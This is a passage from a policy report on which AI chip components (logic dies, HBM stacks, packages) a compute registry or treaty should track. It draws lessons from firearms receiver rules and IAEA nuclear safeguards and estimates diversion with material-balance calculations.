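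This argument holds only if whoever completes the accelerator registers it, and Huawei had good reason not to register the 910C. Supporters of starting registration at the fab therefore want the first record to come from a company with no reason to avoid registering, such as TSMC or one of the three large memory makers.

Whether a registry should start with finished chips or with dies and memory depends on its purpose. The Chip Security Act mainly concerns GPUs that NVIDIA and AMD sell abroad. Their dies already pass through companies that have good reason to obey the United States, so it is sensible to start with finished units. A treaty has to deal with a government that designs chips, controls a foundry and may want to keep some accelerators secret. Such a government would finish the accelerators itself, so the other parties would need to count the dies and memory before the accelerators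 are finished.

Fab monitoring has two large weaknesses. First, Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that it may be politically difficult because of the access it requires, and a government that planned to cheat would have the most reason to refuse. Second, a monitor who arrives at a fab in 2027 can't count the dies that left it in 2024, so a treaty would also need an opening inventory of die banks and stored memory. If that inventory covered only finished chips, as a visit to data centres would, a country could keep its stockpile of parts and assemble accelerators from it for years while the fab count remained accurate.

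The table compares what the proposals would record. Most of the entries on loose parts and write-offs are inferences from how each scheme works, because the proposals other than the MIRI draft deal mainly with finished chips.

| Proposal | Item recorded | Starting point | Loose parts | Write-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's directory | AI chips and their owners | Monitoring of the supply chain | No entry until they form a chip | An inspector would need to see the dead chip |
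| Convergence Analysis | High-end AI chips | Manufacture, reported by the vendor | No entry | Transfer reports cover sales, not scrapping |
| Scher and Thiergart | AI chips | Declaration and inspection, or the fab | Dies visible only if monitoring starts at the fab | Cameras could show a unit leaving |
| MIRI's draft treaty | AI chips, with the factories that make them | Fabrication | Covers logic and HBM production | Apparently remain under control until certified destruction |
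| Chip Security Act, June 2026 version | Data-centre AI chips and products containing them | Export; the record is optional | HBM apparently included, dies doubtful, empty boards excluded | No procedure; companies giving assurances must control disposal |
| CSET's ping system | Working chips and their intended locations | When the chip can first reply | Can't reply | A missing reply can prompt an inspection |

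## How firearms and nuclear rules decide which part to register

The chip-tracking proposals differ on how complete an object must be before it is recorded. Governments settled the same question for firearms and nuclear material decades ago. Both sets of rules left a gap, and governments later moved the point where records begin back towards the raw material.

### The receiver and the unfinished receiver

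The US Gun Control Act of 1968 covers any weapon that fires a projectile with an explosive, or that "may readily be converted" to do so. As the ABA Journal notes, it also covers "the frame or receiver of any such weapon". The receiver, called a frame on a handgun, houses the firing mechanism. Manufacturers put the serial number on it, and a barrel or trigger can be sold separately without a serial number or a background check on the buyer.

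Earlier federal law had treated any part of a gun as a firearm. A Senate report on the 1968 act explained that controlling every small part had proved impractical, so Congress settled on one part, the receiver. This was a sensible choice because every gun needs a receiver, and it usually lasts as long as the gun does.

Sellers then began offering unfinished pieces that lacked a few holes and cuts, known as "80%" frames or receivers, often in a kit with the other parts. The buyer finished the piece at home. Sellers treated the unfinished piece as a lump of metal or plastic, not a firearm, so it carried no serial number. The Congressional Research Service's *Privately Made and Unmarked Firearms* describes the concern this caused at the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which could not trace unmarked guns used in shootings.

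TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) cites an ATF figure of about 45,240 suspected privately made guns recovered from potential crime scenes between 2016 and 2021, or roughly 7,500 a year. The total probably includes some guns made without a kit, and it excludes guns that police never found.

### The 2022 rule and the courts

ATF's *Definition of ‘Frame or Receiver’ and Identification of Firearms* (2022) extended the definition to kits and to unfinished receivers that a buyer could readily complete. From August 2022, companies selling them had to get a licence, put a serial number on each product and run background checks. People could still make a gun for their own use without giving it a serial number.

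The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in March 2025, in Bondi v. VanDerStok. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains that the challengers argued that such guns fell outside the 1968 act altogether. To reject that argument, the Court only had to find that the act covered "some" kits and unfinished receivers. It didn't decide whether the act covered each product, and it didn't consider whether the rule was constitutional.

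On 17 August 2026, Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, found ATF's rule unconstitutional. He held that it infringed the right to bear arms and was too vague. ATF weighs eight factors, including time, expertise, equipment and expense, to decide whether somebody can "readily" finish a part. O'Connor held that this left people guessing when a piece of plastic became a firearm.

His injunction protects Defense Distributed, a company that sells unfinished frames, and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The members' protection covers only some of the company's products, according to The Daily Record's *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026). Everyone else must still obey the rule (Clements, 2026, *Federal judge strikes down Biden-era ‘ghost gun’ restrictions*). The government can appeal, and it had seemed willing to defend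 the rule. The Western Journal's *Trump DOJ Keeps Biden-Era Gun Rule* quotes a Justice Department lawyer's email saying that the government had decided to keep the definition.

State laws face similar challenges. In September a federal judge ruled against Delaware's ban on unfinished receivers, partly because she considered them functionally no different from firearms, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gun-Rights Group Asks Judge To Stick With Ruling That Tossed 'Ghost Gun'*. Delaware has asked her to reconsider. The part's similarity to a finished gun is also the best reason for putting a serial number on it.

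Kit makers have therefore had to pay for licences, marking and checks under the extension, and the government has spent four years in litigation over it. It is harder to say whether the extension has reduced the number of untraceable guns. ATF's figure of 45,240 ends before the rule took effect, and later recoveries would be hard to interpret because an investigator who finds an unmarked gun can't look up when the kit was sold, so the sale may have been lawful at the time. A chip registry would have the same problem with dies made before it began.

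### Where nuclear accounting starts and stops

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, sets out the standard terms for countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. Under paragraph 34(c), full accounting begins when material pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. Inspectors don't account for less refined material, such as uranium in mines or ore-processing plants, but governments report exports and imports of it, with a few exceptions.

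The drafters chose purity because weapons need refined material. Under the agreement, inspectors must concentrate on the stages from which somebody could readily make a weapon, and do as little as possible elsewhere. A mine moves huge tonnages of ore, and accounting for all the uranium in it would take a lot of work to protect material that still needs several industrial steps before it can be used in a weapon.

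Under paragraph 11, accounting ends when the IAEA determines that the material has been used up, is too diluted to matter for safeguards or has become "practicably irrecoverable". If a government considers recovery from waste impractical only for now, it has to consult the agency about what safeguards should continue.

Nuclear rules can exempt small quantities, but the limit applies to the whole country. A government may exempt one kilogram of plutonium in total, for example, not one kilogram for each laboratory. A chip registry could treat prototypes the same way. If a country could have 100 unregistered samples at a time, the rack that Gigabyte called a sample would have taken up 72 of the 100.

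### What Iraq built outside the accounts

Iraq had accepted these safeguards, and inspectors visited its declared nuclear site at Tuwaitha. According to the Washington Institute, the IAEA found about thirty sites doing nuclear work after the 1991 Gulf War, and Iraq had declared only Tuwaitha as containing nuclear material. In their 1991 report to the IAEA, the inspectors concluded that Iraq had been pursuing an undeclared programme to enrich uranium with electromagnets. Iraq had also worked on centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, at a separate site in the Baghdad suburbs.

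Iraq made feed for its electromagnetic programme by concentrating uranium from its own ore and converting it in industrial quantities, according to IAEA findings republished by the Acronym Institute. It therefore didn't need to divert uranium already in the accounts. The ore processing was exempt from full accounting, but the feed almost certainly wasn't, because it was made for enrichment. Iraq was therefore breaking its agreement, whereas most sellers of unfinished receivers could claim to be obeying the law. Requiring full accounting from an earlier stage would have given Iraq one more thing to conceal. The larger weakness was that routine inspections took place at agreed points in declared facilities, so inspectors could confirm every entry in the accounts without learning what Iraq had left out.

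*The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from the American national laboratory PNNL, credits experience in North Korea and South Africa, as well as Iraq, with prompting the reform that followed.

### Declaring who makes the components

The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997), or INFCIRC/540, requires governments that adopt it to declare much more than nuclear material, including every place that carries out any of 15 listed activities and the scale of its operations. The first activity is making centrifuge rotor tubes or assembling centrifuges. A rotor tube is the thin-walled cylinder that spins inside the centrifuge, and it must be strong and precisely made to survive speeds of 300 metres a second or more. Another listed activity is making electromagnetic separators, the technology used in Iraq's main hidden programme.

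The declaration registers factories rather than individual parts. A government updates it once a year and doesn't have to give serial numbers or an exact count for the tubes. Export reports are more detailed. Every quarter, the exporting government reports the identity and quantity of listed equipment, including rotor tubes, and where the buyer intends to use it.

The protocol also extended reporting to the start and end of the nuclear fuel cycle. Governments now report the capacity of their uranium mines and larger stocks of less refined uranium, though without detailed accounts. They must also report where they keep certain waste containing plutonium or highly enriched uranium after safeguards on it have ended, and give 180 days' notice before processing it further. As methods improve, scrap that was once irrecoverable can become recoverable, whether it is plutonium in waste or memory in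 a failed package.

The burden on manufacturers seems modest. Under American arrangements described in the *Draft Handbook for Locations*, a company that makes zirconium tubes for reactors would file three forms. Under the protocol, inspectors are not to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". They normally give at least 24 hours' notice of a visit, and governments can restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets. Those limits made the protocol easier to accept, but because of them a false declaration may go unchecked for years.

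The protocol's benefit is difficult to measure because nobody can count the secret programmes it discouraged, but the clearest gain is legal. Under the 1972 terms, a workshop that made rotor tubes and held no uranium was outside the accounts. In a country that has adopted the protocol, failing to declare that workshop is a violation, and an inspector who learns of it can demand an explanation before any uranium arrives. The protocol does not bind a country that declines it. When two new nuclear sites came to light in Iran, the Washington Institute noted that Iran had refused to adopt it.

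### How well the comparison fits accelerators

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) compares AI and nuclear verification at length. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking an agreement on AI chips need not be harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. He recommends, among other things, starting with an incomplete system that has the authority to close its gaps quickly.

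The firearms and nuclear histories support him on speed. The IAEA's governing board can amend the protocol's lists of activities and equipment on expert advice, and a change takes effect four months later. ATF had to stretch a definition that Congress wrote 54 years earlier, and the courts are still arguing about the result. Accelerators change much faster than guns, so a law that permanently named one part could soon name the wrong one. Huawei was short of logic dies when it turned to TSMC's, but by 2026 it was short of memory.

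The table sets the nuclear rules beside their nearest equivalents for accelerators.

| Nuclear rule | Nearest equivalent for accelerators |
|---|---|
| No accounting in mines and ore plants | No entries for wafers still being processed |
| Full accounting once refined material leaves its process stage | Counts of finished wafers leaving the fab and memory stacks leaving the memory plant |
| Small exemptions with a national limit | A national limit on unregistered samples |
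| Accounting ends when the agency finds material irrecoverable | A write-off once an inspector has seen the silicon destroyed |
| Annual declarations by makers of listed components | Annual declarations by foundries, memory makers and packaging houses |

The fourth row excludes most of what an owner would call scrap, because the memory in a dead package is often recoverable.

Like a firearm's receiver, a logic die is a part the finished product can't work without. But someone with an unfinished receiver could complete it with ordinary tools and buy the other parts without leaving a record, while someone with a logic die still needs scarce HBM and a packaging line. Losing track of one die is therefore less serious than losing track of one receiver. The danger comes from a company like Huawei, which can store millions of dies while it looks for memory.

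The vagueness that troubled O'Connor would be a smaller problem for dies. Only a fab can complete a half-processed wafer, so there is little reason to sell one to a smuggler. The registry should still count wafers when they leave the fab, or a foundry could avoid registering them by shipping them untested. A registry of finished accelerators is more vulnerable to the trick used with unfinished gun receivers. A packaging house could mount the logic dies, leave off the memory and ship the result as an unfinished part, for another company to complete in a place with no registration.

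The most obvious difference between AI dies and centrifuges is how many there are. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's main enrichment plant, at Natanz, to 5,060 centrifuges and let inspectors monitor rotor tubes for 20 years. At Epoch AI's central estimate of yield, TSMC would get that many good Blackwell dies from about 130 wafers, so monitoring each die as inspectors did rotor tubes would be a much larger job.

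Registering each die may also be unnecessary. Nuclear accounts record material in batches, and a regulator could likewise follow each lot of dies from the fab to the packaging house. Dies are also easier to account for than uranium, because inspectors can count them exactly, whereas weighing uranium or sampling a liquid involves measurement error. But inspectors can't take the foundry's figure for how many dies work on trust. That figure is secret, but nuclear rules already accommodate commercial secrets by letting a government ask the IAEA to draw a separate accounting boundary around a commercially sensitive step.

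It is less clear which nuclear object a die corresponds to. If the controlled product is the accelerator, dies are like refined uranium, and inspectors should check that the quantities produced match the quantities used, shipped and in stock. If the controlled product is the AI model that accelerators train, the accelerator is like a centrifuge and the die is like its rotor tube, so a yearly declaration from each factory might be enough. The Sophgo case favours the first reading for dies sold to outside customers, because TSMC could have truthfully declared its fabs and their output every year without anyone noticing that 2.9 million dies had gone to the wrong company.

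A report like the protocol's quarterly export declaration would have helped more, because Sophgo would have had to say where it intended to use the dies, and an inspector could have visited that address. But export reports can't cover dies that SMIC makes for Huawei inside China, just as they couldn't have covered the uranium Iraq took from its own ore.

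## Which components are worth registering

A registrar of accelerators, like a nuclear inspector, can't track everything and has to choose among logic dies, HBM stacks, interposers, packages and server boards. A part is worth registering if people have diverted it in quantity, or easily could, and somebody can count it at a reasonable cost.

### How the cases compare

Only the TSMC dies that reached Huawei and the HBM that Chinese companies bought before US controls took effect were enough for more than a million accelerators. The other cases are much smaller or have no reliable figure.

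| Case | What moved | Accelerators it could supply | What a registry of finished units would have held |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies for Huawei | About 2.9 million logic dies | Up to 1.45 million | Nothing until Huawei made an entry |
| HBM bought before the controls | About 13 million stacks | Up to 1.6 million | Nothing until Huawei made an entry |
| HBM attached to weak processors | Unknown | Perhaps 80,000 in 2026 | Nothing, if slow packages were exempt |
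| Repairs in Shenzhen | Up to 8,400 GPUs a year at two firms | 8,400 a year | Entries under the last lawful owner |
| Rejected dies | No confirmed case | Unknown | Nothing |
| Rebuilt gaming cards | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing, if it covered only data-centre products |
| Supermicro servers | About 80,000 GPUs, if all reached China | 80,000 | Entries with a false location |

Epoch AI inferred the number of GPUs in the Supermicro case from the $2.5 billion of purchases. Its figure of 80,000 for weak processors, which it calls a scenario, is much less certain. Epoch AI assumed that all of CoAsia's and Faraday's revenue above the normal level came from restricted memory sold at $15 a gigabyte, and that 80% of this memory went to Huawei. If the sellers charged more, the same revenue would mean fewer stacks. The calculation also assumes that the memory was recent enough for Huawei's 950DT, although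 the original allegation concerned HBM2E, which doesn't suit that chip.

### Diverted parts beside smuggled chips

For comparison, Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought finished chips totaling between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the rated computing power of one H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power.

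Epoch AI estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways. It took public allegations, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and then scaled up the result on the assumption that about a quarter of diversion comes to light. Separately, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each probably handles in a year. The median estimates were 530,000 and 700,000, respectively. The detection rate is an educated guess based on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the wide range is appropriate.

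Huawei's output can also be measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures for 2026 imply that a 910C is worth about 0.8 of an H100, and a 910B, which has one die instead of two, about half that. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei used foreign memory in roughly 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, or about 600,000 H100-equivalents in total. The remaining foreign memory should be enough for another 430,000 910Cs in 2026, or about 340,000 H100-equivalents.

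If Epoch AI's median is right, imported parts had therefore given China about as much computing power as smuggled chips had by the end of 2025. A registry that tracked every NVIDIA GPU would have missed 48% of the combined total. The share would be 27% if smuggling was at the top of Epoch AI's range and 67% if it was at the bottom. These totals use on-paper performance, and Huawei's weaker software probably makes its accelerators less useful than the totals suggest. Much of the memory was also legal when Samsung sold it, so the share a registry would miss does not measure how much crime took place.

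### Five tests for each component

The table applies five tests to the main components.

| Component | Makers | Substitutes | Identification | Usefulness when diverted | Cost of tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic die | TSMC, Samsung, Intel; SMIC in China | None for a given design | Foundry records; sometimes a number in the silicon | High for the die's own designer, low for a thief | Moderate, because most advanced dies are for other products |
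| HBM stack | Three large makers; CXMT and XMC in China | Ordinary memory, which is slower | Maker's records; a unique electronic ID is uncertain | High for any designer short of memory | Moderate, because there are so many |
| Interposer | TSMC and other packaging companies | Another company's version | Weak | Low | Low, but with little benefit |
| Package | TSMC and other packaging companies | None | Signing key in NVIDIA's GPUs | Very high | Low, because a registry needs this entry anyway |
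| Server board | Many | A homemade board, usually slower | A label that people can copy | Low without GPUs | Very low |

The package is clearly the best component to register. A logic die is of little use to anyone but its designer, so the main risk is a customer who lies about who the designer is. An HBM stack is easier to resell, so it has to be tracked further along the supply chain.

HBM4, the newest generation, could make the stacks easier to identify. In HBM3E, the controller die at the bottom mostly passes signals through. TrendForce (2025) reports that SK Hynix and Samsung are working with foundries on a more capable logic die for HBM4. A logic die can hold a unique number, as Texas Instruments' chips do. Each stack needs exactly one of these dies, so the foundry's count of dies would provide a check on the memory maker's count of stacks. The check would be less independent for Samsung,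 which has its own foundry. No memory maker seems to have announced using the dies in either way.

The interposer looked like a better candidate two years ago. According to Epoch AI, CoWoS capacity became a chokepoint because conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between logic and memory. Epoch AI also reports that the four largest designers of AI chips used 99% of that capacity in the first quarter of 2025, but TSMC expanded and their share fell to about 84% by the end of the year. China also has large packaging companies, and Huawei seems to have had the 910B packaged there. An interposer has no computing value without dies. Interposer counts are most useful as a check on package counts, since a packaging line that used 1,000 interposers can't have completed 1,100 packages.

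The weakness in registering server boards is identification. In written testimony to a US House committee, Allen cited a December 2024 finding by The Information that smugglers had duplicated the serial numbers of servers already in China before an inspection. The method alleged in the Supermicro case was therefore public a year before the Commerce Department's visit.

### A material balance for memory

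For any part, the material balance is a simple sum:

missing parts = opening stock + parts made − parts in registered accelerators − declared losses − closing stock

Suppose memory makers ship 40 million HBM stacks in a year, enough for 5 million Blackwell GPUs, and no stacks were in stock at the start of the year. If registered accelerators, remaining stocks and declared losses account for 38.8 million stacks, then 1.2 million are missing, enough for 150,000 accelerators with eight stacks each.

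The calculation can be no more accurate than the figure for losses. If inspectors know the losses only to within 2% of output, someone could divert 800,000 stacks, enough to build 100,000 accelerators, and the discrepancy would look like ordinary error.

Actual output is much higher than 40 million stacks. TrendForce forecast in May 2025 that HBM shipments would pass 30 billion gigabits in 2026, which is 3.75 billion gigabytes. That would be 104 million stacks at 36 gigabytes each, as in Blackwell Ultra, or 156 million at 24 gigabytes each, as in the B200.

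Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to produce 5.9 million accelerators in 2026 with 52% of the world's HBM. At eight stacks each, this implies a lower world total of about 91 million stacks. TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) relays a third figure from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, which puts cloud companies' use of high-speed memory at about 3 billion gigabytes, or 83 million stacks of 36 gigabytes. That isn't quite the same quantity, but it is close enough to make 100 million stacks a reasonable round number.

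| | Assumed example | Estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks shipped | 40 million | 100 million |
| Missing, if 97% are accounted for | 1.2 million | 3 million |
| Accelerators from the missing stacks | 150,000 | 375,000 |
| Stacks hidden by a 2% uncertainty | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Accelerators from the hidden stacks | 100,000 | 250,000 |

If the 250,000 accelerators in the last row were 910Cs, they would equal about 200,000 H100s. That is about two-thirds of the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggling, but the diverter could take this amount every year.

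An outsider couldn't get the uncertainty down to 2%. Epoch AI estimates that the more mature kind of CoWoS packaging succeeds 95% to 99% of the time. If that rate applied to all 100 million stacks, 1 to 5 million of them would end up in failed packages. Blackwell uses a newer kind with a lower success rate, so the true loss is probably higher. A packaging house knows how many packages failed, but an inspector would have to count the rejects to confirm the number.

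Stocks also have to be counted on the same day everywhere, or a company could show the same stacks twice. Memory enters the packaging line about eight weeks before the finished accelerator ships, so about 15 million stacks are inside half-finished products at any time. NVIDIA held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. If Epoch AI's assumptions about how much of that was memory for GPUs are right, NVIDIA had about 2.6 million loose stacks, more than the 2% uncertainty for the whole world.

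Finished GPUs can also go unsold for a long time. Reuters reported that NVIDIA had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. With six memory stacks each, they contained about 4.2 million stacks. A registry that opened an entry only at the first sale would have left all of those stacks unaccounted for, which is a good reason to open the entry at final test.

One case already resembles a material balance for finished GPUs. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, while NVIDIA found equipment equal to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 was a strong reason to investigate, but no one could tell from it where the GPUs were. Epoch AI allows that none of them may have reached China.

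### Serial numbers, batch accounts or packages alone

A registrar could record every part by serial number, keep accounts of batches at each factory, or ignore parts until packaging is complete. If each package uses eight memory stacks and two large logic dies, 100 million stacks are enough for about 12.5 million packages, which would contain 25 million logic dies.

| Level of effort | Records a year | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
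|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number on every part | About 125 million, plus packages | Which customer first bought a part found in a teardown | Parts from factories outside the system |
| Batch accounts at each factory | Tens of thousands, plus packages | How many parts are missing, and between which two sites | Which individual parts are missing |
| Registration only at packaging | About 12.5 million packages | Finished units that later disappear | Any part that never reaches a registered package |

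Batch accounts would add few records. Epoch AI estimates the world supply of the most advanced logic wafers in 2025 at 3.2 to 3.5 million, so the 12% share of the four largest AI chip designers was about 400,000 wafers. At the usual 25 wafers per lot, that is about 16,000 lots, or 44 a day. If memory makers reported HBM in batches of 5,000 stacks, 100 million stacks would add 20,000 batches.

There seems to be no published estimate of the cost of upstream registration. As a rough guide, if 50 factories and packaging sites each had four inspectors, at $250,000 a year per inspector, inspection would cost $50 million a year. That is about 0.1% of the $52 billion that Epoch AI estimates the four designers spent on components in 2025. Recording 125 million serial numbers at a dollar each would cost $125 million, which the industry could also afford.

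Errors are a bigger problem than cost. If one record in a thousand were wrong, a system with 125 million serial numbers would produce 125,000 false discrepancies a year, and a real diversion could easily go unnoticed among them. An error in a batch account is easier to resolve because two companies have each counted the same shipment and can recount it.

Serial numbers have the added benefit of letting an inspector trace a memory stack from a dismantled accelerator to the stack's first buyer. A lot number would often do this almost as well, as long as the memory maker didn't split the lot among many customers, so batch accounts are better value for dies and memory. Serial numbers should start with the package, where the signing key already provides one.

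### Secrecy and other uses

Companies would object to batch accounts because the accounts show who is buying what. A memory maker's shipments to NVIDIA and AMD would reveal how many accelerators each planned to build, months before either announced anything. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron compete for those orders and would not want their rivals to see the quantities.

The objection is strong for data on individual customers and yields, but weak for industry totals, which outsiders can already estimate. Epoch AI estimated TSMC's quarterly output of 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 from TSMC's published revenue, and its figures were only 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's. A regulator could keep each company's accounts confidential and publish one worldwide balance a year, after a delay.

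Not all HBM goes into the accelerators a registrar would expect. According to Epoch AI, buyers other than the four largest designers bought about 10% of HBM by value in 2025, down from about 34% in 2024. They include smaller AI companies and makers of other products, such as some network processors and scientific computers. If a tenth of 100 million stacks had no registered destination, 10 million stacks would be unaccounted for, enough for 1.25 million accelerators at eight per accelerator.

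An exemption of that size would make any balance of little use, which is another reason to register every package that contains HBM, even one for a telescope's signal processor. The entry for such a product could be brief, and its maker would reasonably ask to be spared inspections unless it was buying in bulk.

### Accelerators with ordinary memory

Designers can also avoid HBM. Huawei's 950PR probably uses memory similar to the low-power kind in phones and laptops. Epoch AI cites a plan to ship 750,000 of these chips in 2026, half of the Ascend units it expects Huawei to make.

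The 950PR moves data at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the rate of the 910C. Huawei designed it for reading a language model's prompt, a stage that needs a lot of arithmetic relative to the data it moves. Huawei reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which uses the same compute die and is better suited to writing the answer.

Even a complete count of the world's HBM would miss Huawei's 950PR. Each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so 750,000 of them equal about 380,000 H100s, or 43% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. A performance threshold would include them, because the chip's score under US rules would be about 8,000, well above the limit of 4,800. A count of logic dies at SMIC would also include them, if inspectors could get in. A registry should require an entry for any package that meets a performance threshold or contains HBM.

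### How much memory China can make

Memory is a useful control point for the United States partly because Huawei can't source enough of it in China. CXMT and the smaller XMC have begun to change that, but forecasts of Chinese HBM output in 2026 differ by a factor of more than four.

| Forecast | Chinese HBM in 2026 | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | About 2 million stacks | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs |
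| AI Frontiers, February 2026 | About 7 million | About 600,000 with eight stacks each |
| Epoch AI | About 1.6 million stacks, by inference | 240,000 950DTs with four stacks each, for Huawei alone |

AI Frontiers gives a figure of 7 million memory "dies", but it must mean stacks. At eight stacks per accelerator and with 70% of packages working, 7 million stacks are enough for 612,500 accelerators, which matches its total. Seven million single dies would be enough for fewer than 80,000.

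The third row is calculated from Huawei's 240,000 950DTs. They contain 960,000 stacks, but making them takes 1.2 million if a fifth of the packages fail. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, which is a tenth of CXMT's output. The national total is then about 1.6 million stacks.

Much of the disagreement may be about timing. CXMT was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and should reach 30,000 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI accounts for this gradual rise and for the five months between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator, and says these adjustments cut its estimate for Huawei by a factor of four. Without them, the national total would be about 6 million stacks, close to AI Frontiers' figure. Epoch AI's method is better for estimating how many accelerators Huawei can finish in 2026, but the larger number is a fair warning about 2027.

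CXMT doesn't seem to have published a yield for its HBM. The 70% and 80% in these forecasts are assumed success rates for a later step, packaging the accelerator. But Epoch AI's output figures imply a yield. At 30,000 wafers a month, CXMT would use 360,000 a year, which the fourfold adjustment reduces to 90,000. CXMT's share of the 1.6 million stacks is about 1.4 million, or 16 per wafer. A 12-inch wafer has room for about 520 standard-size memory dies, enough for 65 stacks of eight. On these assumptions, about a quarter of the dies end up in a usable stack, so CXMT could raise its output a great deal by improving its yield, without using more wafers.

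Even so, 1.6 million stacks are less than 2% of world production in 2026. Epoch AI expects CXMT to be starting 100,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2028. By then, NVIDIA would have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, down from 73 times in 2026. Restricting Korean memory should still hurt Huawei in 2028, but its slow processors will limit it more than they do now.

Domestic production would also complicate the counting. The Korean and American makers stack their own memory, but Patel and colleagues report that the Chinese packaging companies JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to stack CXMT's wafers. An inspector who counted finished stacks leaving CXMT would miss any that another company assembled, so the count would have to start with the memory wafers.

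### Export controls and a universal registry

The case for registering each component depends partly on whether the aim is to keep parts out of China or to record every accelerator in the world.

| Component | For export controls | For a universal registry |
|---|---|---|
| Logic die | Count the dies made for designers whose ownership is uncertain | Count AI dies at every fab, including SMIC's |
| HBM stack | Follow stacks from the three large makers into packages | Count stacks from every maker, including CXMT and XMC |
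| Interposer | Not worth registering | Use only to check the number of packages |
| Package | Register every one that is fast or contains HBM | The same |
| Server board | Look for orders of boards without GPUs | The same |

Huawei's shortage of memory is a reason to prioritize memory only for export controls, and that reason will weaken as CXMT expands. A universal registry would need to count memory even if every country had plenty, because a hidden accelerator still needs some. CXMT would be another factory to inspect if China took part, but without China, even complete South Korean records would not show how many accelerators contained Chinese memory.

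Export controls can also tolerate a larger leak than a treaty banning large training runs could, because they are meant to preserve a lead. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese makers in 2028, an implausible flow worth over $40 billion, its output would still be only about 11% of NVIDIA's. Under the treaty, the same smuggling would be a disaster, because it would produce about 10 million undeclared H100-equivalents.

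Much smaller amounts would matter to a treaty. The 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate were about what xAI, one of the leading American developers, had at the end of 2025. The stacks hidden by a 2% uncertainty, enough for 200,000 H100-equivalents a year, would match that total in a little over three years. Inspectors enforcing a treaty would therefore need to know losses much more precisely than the 1% tolerance that the United States allows in License Exception HBM. They could do that only by counting the rejected packages themselves.
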